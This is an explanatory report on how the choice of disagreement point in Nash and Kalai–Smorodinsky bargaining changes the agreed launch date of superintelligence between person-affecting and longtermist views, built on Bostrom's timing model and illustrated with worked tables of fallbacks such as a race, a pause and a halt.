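# The choice of disagreement point in bargaining over the pace of AI development

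## Two views of AI pace and what they bargain over

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. Proposals range from building it as fast as possible to banning it worldwide. An early launch could bring cures for disease and ageing to people now alive, but with a higher risk that the system proves uncontrollable and kills everyone. A later launch leaves more time for safety research, but in the meantime people will die of conditions that a superintelligence might have cured. In this debate, the pace of AI development means how many years from now the launch comes.

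Bargaining theory, a branch of economics, offers a way to find a compromise between sides that want different dates. The compromise it recommends depends on the disagreement point, or fallback, which is the outcome assumed to occur if the sides don't agree, together with each side's utility from that outcome. (Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by that side's own standard.) Changing the fallback usually changes the recommended compromise, even if neither side has changed its views.

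The two sides are moral views. On the person-affecting view, a choice matters for its effects on people who exist now or will exist regardless of the choice. Extinction is then bad because it cuts lives short, and people who would never be born are not among its victims. On the longtermist view, a choice's effects on the long-run future matter most, and the largest of these is whether later generations exist at all. People on opposite sides could agree on every fact, including the chance of catastrophe and the speed of safety research, and still want different dates. Deaths during the wait are a main drawback of waiting on the person-affecting view, whereas longtermists consider them a real loss but a tiny one compared with human extinction.

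### The person-affecting case for an early launch

Bostrom (2026), *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives the most detailed model of the person-affecting case, although Bostrom is better known for emphasizing the impersonal case. He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, he assumes the average living person has 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth minus the median age. With it, he supposes that rejuvenation medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, expected remaining life is (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which exceeds 40 years if x is below about 97%.

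That result depends almost entirely on the ratio of 40 to 1,400. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 instead of 40, the tolerable risk drops to 33%. If life after the launch were also twice as good as life before it, the thresholds would rise from 97% and 33% to 98.6% and 67%. The calculation also values years linearly, so one life of 1,400 years is worth as much as 35 lives of 40 years. Bostrom concedes that few people would stake their remaining lifespan on a coin toss to double it. On these assumptions, 97% is the risk at which launching stops raising life expectancy, and he has told critics that he does not call that level of risk acceptable.

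A choice of date needs a richer model. Let m₀ = 1/40 be the yearly death rate before the launch and m₁ = 1/1400 the rate after a successful one. Let p₀ be the chance of catastrophe if the launch happened today. Safety work cuts that chance by a fraction g each year, so after t years it stands at p₀e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g). Expected remaining life-years from a launch at date t are then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) · (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

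The first term counts the years a person can expect to live while waiting. The second multiplies the chance of surviving the wait by the chance that the launch succeeds, and then by the 1,400 years that success brings. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best date:

t* = (1/r) · ln[ p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁) ]

If the expression inside the logarithm is 1 or less, the best date is now.

The formula can be rearranged into a simpler stopping rule: a person-affecting planner waits until the remaining risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), then launches. If risk falls by 10% a year, this threshold is 18.6%, so the planner waits about eight months when the initial risk is 20% and 9.4 years when it is 50%. Faster safety work lowers the threshold because each extra month of waiting reduces risk more. With no safety progress, the threshold is 97%, the same as in the simple choice between launching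 now and never. The published table of waiting times matches the formula except for one entry. In the online post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the wait for a 95% initial risk and 1% yearly progress is listed as 14.3 years, but the formula gives about 31.

Bostrom then relaxes the assumptions in turn. A 3% discount on future years delays the launch, because it reduces the value of the centuries afterward much more than the weight given to the danger of dying soon. With a 20% initial risk and 10% yearly progress, the wait grows from eight months to 2.6 years. Doubling the quality of life after launch, with the discount still in place, reduces the wait to zero. Adding diminishing returns to extra years of life raises it to 1.1 years. These changes are modest, but the assumptions matter much more where safety progress is slow. With a 50% initial risk and 1% yearly progress, people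 launch at once in the basic model, but adding only the discount makes the wait 29 years.

In a further version, the speed of safety work varies. Researchers probably learn fastest when they can test the finished system before release, so in many of Bostrom's scenarios the best plan, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach that stage quickly and pause there for some months or a few years.

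People alive today also differ in which launch date would be best for them. The old and the sick have less time to wait, and people whose lives are poor or miserable have less to lose. Under the stopping rule, with 10% yearly progress, a person with ten years left would do best with a launch when the risk is about 48%, and a person with sixty years left would wait until it falls to 13%. Bostrom's population-wide figures average over these conflicting interests, and he argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would move the date even earlier.

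Bostrom does not offer any of this as his overall verdict. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* treats the person-affecting stance as one lens among several and sets aside the "impersonal" perspective, which takes in all possible future generations. In discussion of the paper, he has described the stance as a possible component of a more plausible view, or as a caucus in a "moral parliament", a way of handling moral uncertainty that treats rival theories as delegates who must agree on a common policy. The analysis from the impersonal perspective does not exist yet, and Bostrom's preface to the online version leaves it to future work that "might never get done".

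### The longtermist case for patience

Its main premises, however, are in *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), which he wrote more than twenty years earlier. That paper starts from what seems to be an argument for haste. The local supercluster of galaxies holds about 10¹³ stars, and an advanced civilisation could use their energy to support an enormous population. Even if each star supported only ten billion biological humans, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would forfeit more than 10¹³ potential lives. If minds could run on computers, the loss would be nearer 10²⁹ lives per second.

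The argument reverses once it includes the risk of never getting there. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people could realistically cause a delay of only years or decades. If the future lasts more than a billion years, a one-percentage-point gain in safety is worth a delay of more than ten million years. Bostrom therefore advised utilitarians to minimise existential risk, which he defines as the risk of an outcome that destroys Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtails its potential. A permanent ban on superintelligence might also curtail that potential, so a longtermist has reason to delay its launch but not to prevent it forever.

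In the same paper, Bostrom observed that a total utilitarian (who counts the welfare of everyone who will ever live) should always choose safety over speed, whereas a person-affecting utilitarian must weigh the risk that present people die of old age against the risk that they die in a catastrophe. The 2026 model quantifies the person-affecting utilitarian's tradeoff.

A small extension of the model gives numbers for the longtermist view too. Waiting is also risky for a longtermist, because an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war could end humanity's future before any launch. Suppose that such dangers carry a constant extinction risk of h a year, that a successful launch removes them, and that delay does no other harm. Humanity's chance of survival is then highest if the launch happens when AI risk has fallen to h/(h + r). This is almost the person-affecting rule, with the species' yearly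 risk of extinction in place of a person's yearly risk of death, which is 2.5% in Bostrom's model. Assuming that h is 0.1%, the two views compare as follows for an initial AI risk of 20%.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Person-affecting: risk at launch | Person-affecting: wait | Longtermist: risk at launch | Longtermist: wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | none | 9.0% | 79 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 0.94% | 29 years |
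| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 0.14% | 7 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 0.04% | 2.7 years |

The two planners in each row agree on every input. The gap between their best dates depends mostly on the speed of safety work. It is little more than a year when research is very fast and a lifetime when it is slow. The longtermist column is also sensitive to h, the background danger. If h were zero, the only downside of waiting would be the delay itself. Treating ten million years of delay as equal to one percentage point of risk, the best date in the 10% row would then be about 160 years away.

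In a footnote to the 2026 paper, Bostrom allows the catastrophe probability to stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. His model therefore gives the same score to a 20% chance that everyone dies and to the certain death of a random 20% of people. A longtermist would consider the first far worse, because it could leave no one to rebuild.

### Do existing people want only more life?

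The main reply to the 2026 paper is that people alive today care about more than their own remaining years. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom complains that the paper considers only people now living, and considers their well-being instead of their preferences. He cares about future generations, and a model that counts only his life-years omits that preference. He also doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a life of a thousand years. He wants informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone takes such a step, and he faults Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

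Bostrom discusses care for others, but only for others who already exist. An old person may favour a later date for the sake of a grandchild, and a young person an earlier date for the sake of a parent, and he thinks the two roughly cancel. He grants in a footnote that people may also have preferences about future generations. The strength of these preferences is hard to establish. Governments plan the storage of nuclear waste over centuries, which suggests some concern for the unborn, yet they spend far more on the comfort of present citizens, and family sizes are falling in much of the world. But very few people would be indifferent to human extinction, even if everyone now alive could finish a happy life first. This seems enough to show that the pure model misdescribes what most people want and that a more accurate model would put their preferred date later, though how much later is unknown.

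The objection's force depends on who is bargaining. If the bargain is between one person's own moral views, the longtermist view already accounts for people not yet born, and adding the same concern to the person-affecting utilities would count it twice. If the bargain is between actual people, they bargain on their actual preferences, so a negotiator who assumed that the public cared only about life-years would misrepresent it.

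### Feasible set, Pareto frontier and disagreement point

The obvious way to combine two views is to add up their valuations, each multiplied by the probability that the view is correct. This requires an exchange rate between, say, a year of life for a living person and a fraction of a percentage point in the chance of human survival, and there may be no fact that determines one. It also invites what philosophers call fanaticism. With 10²⁹ lives a second at stake, longtermism could outweigh everything else even if it had only a small probability of being correct. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, explore bargaining as an alternative that needs no common unit. They tentatively conclude that bargaining does worse overall than at least one version of the adding-up method, though they do not think the matter is clear-cut.

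Three parts of a bargaining problem bear on pace. The first is the feasible set, which contains every pair of utilities that the two sides could get from some agreement. Each launch date yields one such pair, and so does a lottery between dates, such as a coin toss. In the 10% row of the table, a launch after eight months gives living people about 1,121 expected life-years each and gives humanity an 81% chance of a long future. A launch after ten years gives about 1,023 life-years and a 92% chance, and a launch after 29 years gives about 692 life-years and a 96% chance.

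The Pareto frontier is the part of the feasible set where neither side can do better without the other doing worse. In this example it excludes a launch tomorrow, because both sides prefer to wait eight months, and a launch after sixty years, because both prefer 29. Any agreement worth making is a date between eight months and 29 years, or a lottery over such dates. A launch after ten years shows why there is something to bargain about. Compared with each side's favourite date, living people lose under a tenth of their expected years and the longtermist loses about four percentage points of survival probability.

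The disagreement point, or fallback, is the pair of utilities that the sides get if they do not agree, and it need not lie on the frontier. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give two reasons why it is crucial. First, an agreement is not a serious candidate if it leaves either side worse off than the fallback would. Second, a side that has little to gain from agreeing is in a stronger position, because failure would hurt it less. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, the best-known rules for choosing a point on the frontier, both measure each side's gain relative to the fallback, so the agreed date depends on it.

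### One uncertain agent, or several real parties

These ideas apply to two different situations. In the first, a single agent (a philanthropist, say, or an adviser to a government) is unsure which moral view is right and treats the decision as a bargain between the views. Each view's bargaining weight is its credence, the probability the agent gives it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that the bargaining is "only metaphorical", and they see no obvious fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree. The agent therefore has to choose a fallback, and on their account a good choice is one that yields sensible advice. This risks circularity, because the agent must already have some idea of what sensible advice about pace would be.

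In the second situation, the parties are real states, companies, or blocs of voters. Their talks can actually fail, and what developers would do afterwards is an empirical question, even if it is hard to answer. The parties can try to change the answer before talks begin. They also seldom correspond neatly to the two moral views. A government may include people who hold each view and have aims that belong to neither, such as staying ahead of a rival. The bargaining weights come from power and patience, and need not depend on anyone's credence in a moral theory.

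Three possible fallbacks recur in arguments about pace. In an unrestrained race, developers launch as soon as they can and skip safety work that would delay them. The current trajectory is the pace and precautions we should expect if present policies continue and nobody makes a new agreement. In a pause, frontier development stops, either permanently or for a limited period such as fifty years.

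## How the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions use the fallback

A bargaining calculation represents each of these fallbacks as a pair of utilities, d₁ on the person-affecting view and d₂ on the longtermist view. Each possible agreement is also a pair, u₁ and u₂, and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions each select one agreement. The basic algebra is the same whether the bargainers are two real parties or two moral views within one uncertain agent.

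### Nash's product of gains

The mathematician John Nash published his solution in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He did not try to predict how talks would go. He listed four conditions (axioms) that a reasonable rule should meet:

- Efficiency: the agreement lies on the Pareto frontier.
- Symmetry: if the two sides' positions are interchangeable, they get the same utility.
- Scale invariance: a change in the units or the zero point of one side's utility scale makes no difference to the agreement.
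- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options disappear, but the fallback and the agreement that the rule selected both remain, the rule still selects that agreement.

Nash proved that exactly one rule meets all four. Among the agreements that leave neither side below its fallback, it selects the one that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Each bracket is one side's gain over the fallback. The rule multiplies the gains, so an agreement that leaves one side at its fallback scores zero, however well the other side does.

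For an uncertain agent, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a weighted version in which each view's credence, p₁ or p₂, becomes an exponent:

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂

Exponents add when equal terms are multiplied, so it makes no difference whether the agent counts longtermism as one view with 40% credence or as two identical views with 20% each. Maximising this product is the same as maximising p₁ ln(u₁ − d₁) + p₂ ln(u₂ − d₂), the expected logarithm of the gain. A small increase in a view's utility then counts in proportion to the view's credence divided by its gain so far, so each unit counts heavily for a view that is still close to its fallback. The two views don't come with a rate for trading one's utility against the other's, and the fallback helps to set that rate.

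One of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's objections also stems from the logarithm. They imagine a philanthropist deciding between funding poverty relief and funding animal welfare. If value is linear in money, the Nash solution favours splitting the budget, but it ranks a weighted coin toss that sends the whole budget to one cause just as highly. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split the budget would be happy to toss the coin. Similarly, the rule ranks a compromise launch date and a lottery over an early and a late launch equally if both give each view the same expected utility.

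Their other main objection is that the answer depends on which issues the agent bargains over together. In their example, an agent divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism and commonsense morality. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to reducing extinction risk or to local homeless people. If she takes the decisions separately, the Nash solution has her toss a fair coin for each. If she takes them together, she lets the two die and funds the work on extinction risk, so each view gets its preferred option on the issue where it has more at stake. A bargain over pace alone could likewise give a different date from a bargain over pace and safety spending together, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see no principled way to decide which issues to include.

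### The equal-fraction rule of Kalai and Smorodinsky

The most disputed of Nash's axioms is independence of irrelevant alternatives. An example with three launch dates shows why. It takes its utilities from an abstract case in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt and adds the launch dates as labels. An early launch is worth 1 on the person-affecting view and 0 on the longtermist view, a late launch is worth 0 and 1 respectively, and a middle date is worth 0.7 on both. Lotteries between the dates are allowed, and the fallback is worth 0 to each side. The Nash solution selects the middle date for any split of credence between 30:70 and 70:30.

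Now suppose a discovery in safety research makes the early launch much less dangerous, so that it is worth 0.65 to longtermists instead of 0. For any level of utility that living people might demand, longtermists can now get at least as much as before, and usually more. But with equal weights, the Nash solution moves to the early launch, which leaves longtermists worse off, with 0.65 instead of 0.7.

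Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule that avoids this. They kept efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance, and replaced the disputed axiom with monotonicity. Suppose one side's best feasible outcome stays the same and, for every utility level this side might demand, the most the other side can get rises or stays the same. Monotonicity then requires that the other side's payoff doesn't fall. Again, only one rule, the one they proposed, meets all four conditions.

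To apply it, first find the ideal point (b₁, b₂). As Bossert (1994), in *Disagreement point monotonicity, transfer responsiveness, and the egalitarian bargaining solution*, defines it, b₁ is the most that side 1 could get from any agreement that leaves both sides at or above their fallbacks, and b₂ is the same for side 2. The two ideals are usually incompatible, because each side's favourite agreement tends to be bad for the other. The solution is the efficient agreement at which

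(u₁ − d₁)/(b₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂)/(b₂ − d₂)

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could have had. On a graph, the solution is the point where a straight line from the fallback to the ideal point crosses the Pareto frontier. In the example, the ideal point is (1, 1) before and after the safety discovery. The agreement moves from (0.7, 0.7) to (0.74, 0.74), so both sides benefit.

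Defenders of Nash's axiom can point to what happens if the early launch is removed from the original three dates. Nobody was going to choose it, and the Nash solution stays at the middle date. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to (0.54, 0.77), because the most that living people could hope for has fallen from 1 to 0.7. Whether that move is reasonable depends on whether a side's unrealised hopes give it any claim on the outcome. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that game theorists suggested in the 1950s that a change in the best a player can attain might change the player's "levels of aspiration" and so the right agreement. They think the suggestion has about as much merit for moral views as for people.

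The plain Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does not take credence into account. It gives each view the same fraction of its possible gain, whether the agent's credence in longtermism is 50% or 5%. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave the rule out of their study to limit its scope, so the Nash version is the better developed of the two for an uncertain agent.

### A straight frontier and a bent one

The fallback appears once in each bracket of the Nash product. It enters the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule twice, as the point from which gains are measured and as a limit on the ideal point. If living people's fallback improves, they will no longer accept some of the agreements that longtermists like best, so b₂ falls.

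With a straight frontier, this makes no difference to the result. Suppose that u₁ + u₂ = 1, as when two sides divide a fixed sum. The Nash product is then (u₁ − d₁)(1 − u₁ − d₂), and setting its derivative to zero gives

u₁ = (1 + d₁ − d₂)/2

Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, side 1 can get at most 1 − d₂ and side 2 at most 1 − d₁, so the largest possible gain for each is 1 − d₁ − d₂. The solution gives both sides the same fraction of their largest possible gain, so they gain equally, and the formula is the same as Nash's. Each side receives its fallback plus half of what remains. If the fallback is (0.4, 0), the agreement is (0.7, 0.3). Raising a side's fallback raises its payoff by half as much and lowers the other side's payoff by the same amount, so raising d₁ by 0.1 raises u₁ by 0.05 and lowers u₂ by 0.05.

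With credence weights, the Nash formula becomes u₁ = d₁ + p₁(1 − d₁ − d₂), so credence divides only the surplus above the fallback. A view with 10% credence gets a tenth of that surplus, but its result rises by 90% of any improvement in its own fallback, and this percentage is higher for views with less credence.

The frontier is straight when the only choices are two options and lotteries between them. Adding a good compromise bends the frontier outward, and the two rules can then give different results. The next table uses the original three dates and equal weights for both sides. The fallback of living people rises in steps while the longtermist fallback stays at zero.

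| Fallback (living people, longtermists) | Nash agreement | Kalai–Smorodinsky agreement |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.70, 0.70) | (0.70, 0.70) |
| (0.2, 0) | (0.70, 0.70) | (0.74, 0.61) |
| (0.4, 0) | (0.70, 0.70) | (0.78, 0.52) |
| (0.6, 0) | (0.80, 0.47) | (0.82, 0.41) |

The Nash agreement stays at the middle date until living people's fallback exceeds 0.4. Beyond that date, longtermists lose 0.07 for each 0.03 that living people gain, and a lower fallback does not give living people enough bargaining advantage to justify that trade. The Kalai–Smorodinsky agreement moves as soon as living people's fallback rises above zero. At a fallback of (0.4, 0), the new starting point alone would raise living people's utility from 0.70 to 0.75. The drop in the longtermist ideal from 1 to 0.83 accounts for the rest of the rise, to 0.78.

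The corner in this frontier exaggerates the contrast between the two solutions. With a range of possible launch dates, the frontier would be smoother, and the Nash agreement would also move with each change in the fallback. But the frontier for pace still bends, because an intermediate date can give both sides most of what they want. The choice of bargaining rule can therefore matter as well as the choice of fallback.

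### When a better fallback helps

Thomson (1987), in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point*, examined how both solutions respond when one side's fallback improves while the feasible set and the other fallbacks stay the same. That side never ends up worse off, although it may gain nothing, as in the first three Nash rows of the table. If there are only two sides, the other side cannot gain from the change. Parties therefore have a reason to improve their own fallback and to worsen their opponent's, which Nash took up in a later theory of threats.

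Bossert reports Thomson's finding that, in bargains among three or more sides, an improvement in one side's fallback can also benefit another side under both solutions. Such bargains can also produce the transfer paradox, in which one side's fallback improves, another's worsens, and the first side loses or the second gains. These problems could matter to an uncertain agent who adds a third moral view, or to a treaty among several states. The egalitarian solution, which gives every side the same absolute gain over the fallback, avoids both problems, but it requires a common unit for the sides' gains, which moral views may not have.

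The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions assume that an agreement needs everyone's consent. Theory and experiments by Miller, Montero and Vanberg, summarised by the University of Nottingham, show that a good fallback can hurt a party when a majority is enough. The others must offer more to a party with a high fallback, so they may form a majority without it. As a party's fallback improves, its expected payoff rises under unanimity, but under the majority rules they studied it either falls throughout or rises at first and then falls.

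### Why astronomical stakes drop out

Suppose a longtermist multiplies every utility by a trillion, including the utility of the fallback. The Nash product becomes a trillion times larger for every agreement, so the same agreement still has the largest product. In the Kalai–Smorodinsky formula, the trillion cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction. Adding a constant to all of one side's utilities doesn't change either solution.

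The size of Bostrom's estimate of 10²⁹ lives lost per second of delay therefore does not affect either solution. Only each view's comparisons among its own options matter. In the earlier example with yearly safety progress of 10%, raising the chance of a long future from 81% to 92% is nearly three quarters of the gain from raising it from 81% to 96%, whether a longtermist counts percentage points or expected lives. The solutions still reflect how important an issue is to a view compared with other issues, as in the example of the two decisions, but not whether one view's stakes are larger than another's.

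Scale invariance protects the agent from fanaticism, though some would say that it throws away relevant information. If longtermism is true, perhaps the future is worth vastly more than a few centuries of extra life for people now alive, and an uncertain agent should take that into account. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't settle whether fanaticism is a fault. An agent who uses scale-invariant bargaining can consider only the shape of the frontier, the credences and the fallback. Since the credences only affect how the surplus is divided, the fallback has much of the influence that the size of the stakes would otherwise have had.

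### When a view with 1% credence still gets its way

Scale invariance does not rule out fanaticism completely. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider two options, A and B, together with lotteries between them. View 1 prefers A and has most of the credence, and view 2 prefers B. The Nash solution selects B outright if

p₂/p₁ > [(u₁(A) − u₁(B)) / (u₁(B) − d₁)] × [(u₂(B) − d₂) / (u₂(B) − u₂(A))]

The left side is 1/99 if view 2 has 1% credence. The first fraction on the right compares what view 1 gives up by accepting B with what it still gains over the fallback, so it is small if the fallback is terrible for view 1. The second fraction is small if the fallback is almost as good as B for view 2. In either case, view 1 is in a weak bargaining position.

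Suppose each view's preferred option has utility 1 for that view and the other option has utility 0, and the fallback has utility 0 for view 2. The condition then holds if the fallback has utility below −99 for view 1. View 2's preferred option is then chosen outright, despite the 99% weight on view 1, because the fallback is worse for view 1 than that option by more than 99 times the difference between A and B. This could happen when the dispute is minor and the fallback is disastrous, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say it is unclear whether the condition holds in the real cases that make people worry about fanaticism.

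The inequality would be hard to satisfy this way in bargaining over pace. In the same 10% example, suppose longtermism has 1% credence and the only options are a launch after eight months and a launch after 29 years. Living people can expect 1,121 years of life from the early launch and 692 from the late one. Their expectation cannot fall below zero, so even a fallback in which they all die at once is only 692 years worse for them than the late launch. The inequality then holds only if humanity's chance of survival under the fallback is within a quarter of a percentage point of the 96% it would have with the late launch. No plausible fallback kills everyone now alive and still leaves humanity that likely to survive.

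More simply, a low-credence view can come close to winning if it has a good fallback, because neither side accepts less than its fallback, whatever the credences are. On the straight frontier, if the fallback is worth 0 to a view with 99% credence and 0.9 to a view with 1%, the agreement gives the second view 0.901, of which only 0.001 comes from the bargaining. An agent who wants to stop improbable moral views from deciding the launch date therefore has to look at the fallback as well as the credences.

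### Do people bargain this way?

In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) tested whether real bargains follow disagreement payoffs, the amounts people receive if they fail to agree. Subjects in a laboratory divided a sum of money with changing opponents. The computer drew unequal disagreement payoffs at random, and both sides knew them. The straight-line formula predicts that an extra dollar in a subject's own disagreement payoff will raise their agreed share by 50 cents. Subjects responded only about half as much as predicted, both to their own disagreement payoff and to their opponent's. The result held in early and late rounds and when the stakes changed moderately. A simple model in which people also care about the other person's payoff could explain it, but risk aversion could not.

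People may hesitate to exploit an advantage that came from luck. In Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, subjects earned their disagreement payoffs through a repetitive task. In about a quarter of cases, one subject's disagreement payoff exceeded half the total, so that subject would have lost money by accepting an equal split. Some pairs made single, simultaneous demands, while others could exchange offers until time ran out. In most conditions, subjects still responded less to their disagreement payoffs than theory predicts. They came close to the prediction only when they could exchange offers and one of them would have lost money from an equal split.

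Bargainers can strongly favor an equal split. In an earlier experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer, which the 2017 paper describes, one subject in each pair could have taken about four fifths of the money without any agreement, yet many of these pairs divided it equally. But the subjects bargained face to face and signed a joint record of the result, so embarrassment may have played a part.

These findings suggest that the formulas overstate how far a modest difference in fallbacks will move an agreement between real parties. It is uncertain how well they apply to bargaining over pace. Governments negotiating over a launch date have no sum of money to halve, though they might settle on a date midway between their proposals for much the same reason. The experiments also have little bearing on what compromise an uncertain agent should choose, because they measure how students divide cash.

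Judgements about what makes a good compromise are more relevant to that agent. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked American adults to choose the "best compromise" among three health proposals that affected three equally large groups. In one scenario, a proposal would save two groups $101 each on a medical visit and the third group $1, while another would save every group $51. The first has the larger sum and the second the larger product. They used 18 such scenarios, each in four contexts, and collected 216 responses in each of four conditions, which differed in the charts participants saw.

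When the product and the sum favoured different proposals, 54% to 76% of responses matched the product and 11% to 18% matched the sum. The 54% came from participants who saw no chart. They also did little better than chance when both methods favoured the same proposal, so many of them may have found the bare numbers hard to compare. The 76% came from participants who saw a chart designed to make the sum easy to see. A preference for equality alone does not seem to explain the result, because participants also preferred the product to a sum with a penalty for inequality, at every size of penalty for which the two disagreed.

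This is some evidence that multiplying gains fits ordinary ideas of compromise better than adding them does. It doesn't support any particular fallback, because Moore and colleagues gave all three groups the same one and never varied it. Their participants also compared dollars, days or years on a common scale, whereas an agent bargaining between moral views about the pace of AI development has neither a common scale nor an agreed fallback.

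## The agreed launch date under different fallbacks: a worked example

The example below shows how far the agreed launch date moves when only the fallback changes. It is this report's own illustration and combines two published models. Their inputs are guesses, so the dates are useful for comparison with one another but not as forecasts. Both sides have equal weight until the last part of the section, which means 50% credence in each view for an uncertain agent and equal bargaining power for real parties.

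### What each launch date is worth to each side

The person-affecting utility, E(t), is Bostrom's formula for expected remaining life-years. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, it simplifies to

E(t) = 40 + 1360e^(−0.025t) − 280e^(−0.130t)

The longtermist utility, L(t), is the chance that humanity is still there when the launch comes and that the launch goes well:

L(t) = e^(−0.001t) × (1 − 0.2 × 0.9^t)

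The first factor is the chance of surviving a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year until the launch. This side of the example comes from *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021), which uses the same sample figures of 10% and 0.1%. In Binder's model, every successful launch is equally good and nothing that happens before it counts, which suits a longtermist who thinks the centuries after the launch matter far more.

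| Launch (years from now) | Risk at launch | E: expected life-years | L: chance of a long future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1,120 | 80.0% |
| 0.7 | 18.6% | 1,121 | 81.3% |
| 3 | 14.6% | 1,112 | 85.2% |
| 5 | 11.8% | 1,094 | 87.8% |
| 10 | 7.0% | 1,023 | 92.1% |
| 20 | 2.4% | 844 | 95.6% |
| 29 | 0.9% | 692 | 96.2% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 429 | 95.0% |

The Pareto frontier again runs from 0.7 to 29 years, the two sides' favourite dates. Lotteries over these dates add nothing, because for any lottery, some single date is better for both sides. Early delay takes fewer life-years from living people than later delay and improves humanity's chances more. Moving the launch from 0.7 to 5 years takes 27 expected life-years from living people and raises humanity's chances by 6.4 percentage points. Moving it from 20 to 29 years takes 152 life-years and adds only 0.6 points.

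Bostrom's basic model allows a launch at any time, but he says that nobody is yet in a position to launch such a system, so year 0 in this example is best read as the first date on which a launch is possible. The 10% yearly fall in risk is a guess. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) points out that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. In Gan's own scenario, which relies on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, the monthly hazard from a given model would halve in 2.9 months if a leading laboratory put all its computing power into safety research. At 10% a year, the launch risk takes about six and a half years to halve. If safety research reduced risk as fast as in Gan's scenario, the two sides' best dates would be much closer together, and the fallback could move the agreed date by at most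 a few years.

### Seven fallbacks and the dates they lead to

The example includes two versions of the unrestrained race because it is hard to know how much danger the skipped safety work would add. Developers launch at year 0 in both versions. Their shortcuts add nothing to the 20% risk in the mild race, but raise it to 30% in the wasteful race. On the current trajectory, they launch in year 3 with an 18% risk, compared with 14.6% after three years of full safety work.

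During the fifty-year pause, safety research continues at its full rate, and the launch follows in year 50. Under a permanent halt, the launch never happens. Living people then get their ordinary 40 years, and the longtermist utility is zero, because any constant risk of extinction, however small, eventually leads to extinction. Binder concludes that if the background risk never falls below some fixed level, humanity should eventually launch, however dangerous the system is.

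The last two fallbacks are built from the views' own preferences and are meant mainly for an uncertain agent. The even lottery is a coin toss between the two favourite dates, which is the random-dictator point when credences are equal. The worst-of-each point pairs the lowest utility each side gets anywhere on the frontier (692 life-years for living people and an 81.3% chance for longtermists), though no single date gives both.

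| Fallback | E | L | Dates neither side would refuse (years) | Nash date | Kalai–Smorodinsky date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild race (year 0, 20% risk) | 1,120 | 0.80 | 0 to 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Wasteful race (year 0, 30% risk) | 980 | 0.70 | 0 to 12.5 | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| Current trajectory (year 3, 18% risk) | 1,068 | 0.818 | 0.9 to 7.1 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Fifty-year pause | 429 | 0.950 | 17 to 50 | 25 | 23 |
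| Permanent halt | 40 | 0 | any | 5.8 | 7.9 |
| Even lottery over 0.7 and 29 years | 906 | 0.888 | 5.9 to 16.6 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Worst-of-each point | 692 | 0.813 | 0.7 to 29 | 10.6 | 10.6 |

If the fallback is the current trajectory, a launch in year 3 with full safety work gives living people 44.4 more life-years than the fallback and longtermists 3.4 more percentage points, and the product of these gains is about 151. For a launch in year 5, the gains are 26.3 and 6.0, and the product is about 158. The product peaks at about 174 in year 4.1, when the gains are 35.5 and 4.9, so year 4.1 is the Nash date.

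The Kalai–Smorodinsky date depends on each side's largest possible gain. Living people could gain at most 52.8 life-years, from a launch at 0.9 years. Longtermists could gain at most 8.1 points, from a launch at 7.1 years. A launch at 4.3 years gives each side about 63.5% of its maximum.

### How much each side loses matters more than speed

The wasteful race and the mild race both end in a launch at year 0, but the Nash date is 4.1 years for the wasteful race and 0.9 for the mild one. The current trajectory ends in a launch at year 3, and its Nash date is also 4.1. The date of the agreement therefore depends on how much each side would lose without one, not on the launch date of the fallback.

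In the mild race, an immediate launch leaves living people within a year of their best possible life expectancy, so they have no reason to accept more than a short delay. In the wasteful race, an immediate launch loses them 141 life-years relative to their preferred date. They then also need an agreement, and will accept any launch date up to 12.5 years away to get one. Someone who wants an early launch for the sake of living people therefore has a weaker bargaining position in the wasteful race than in the mild one.

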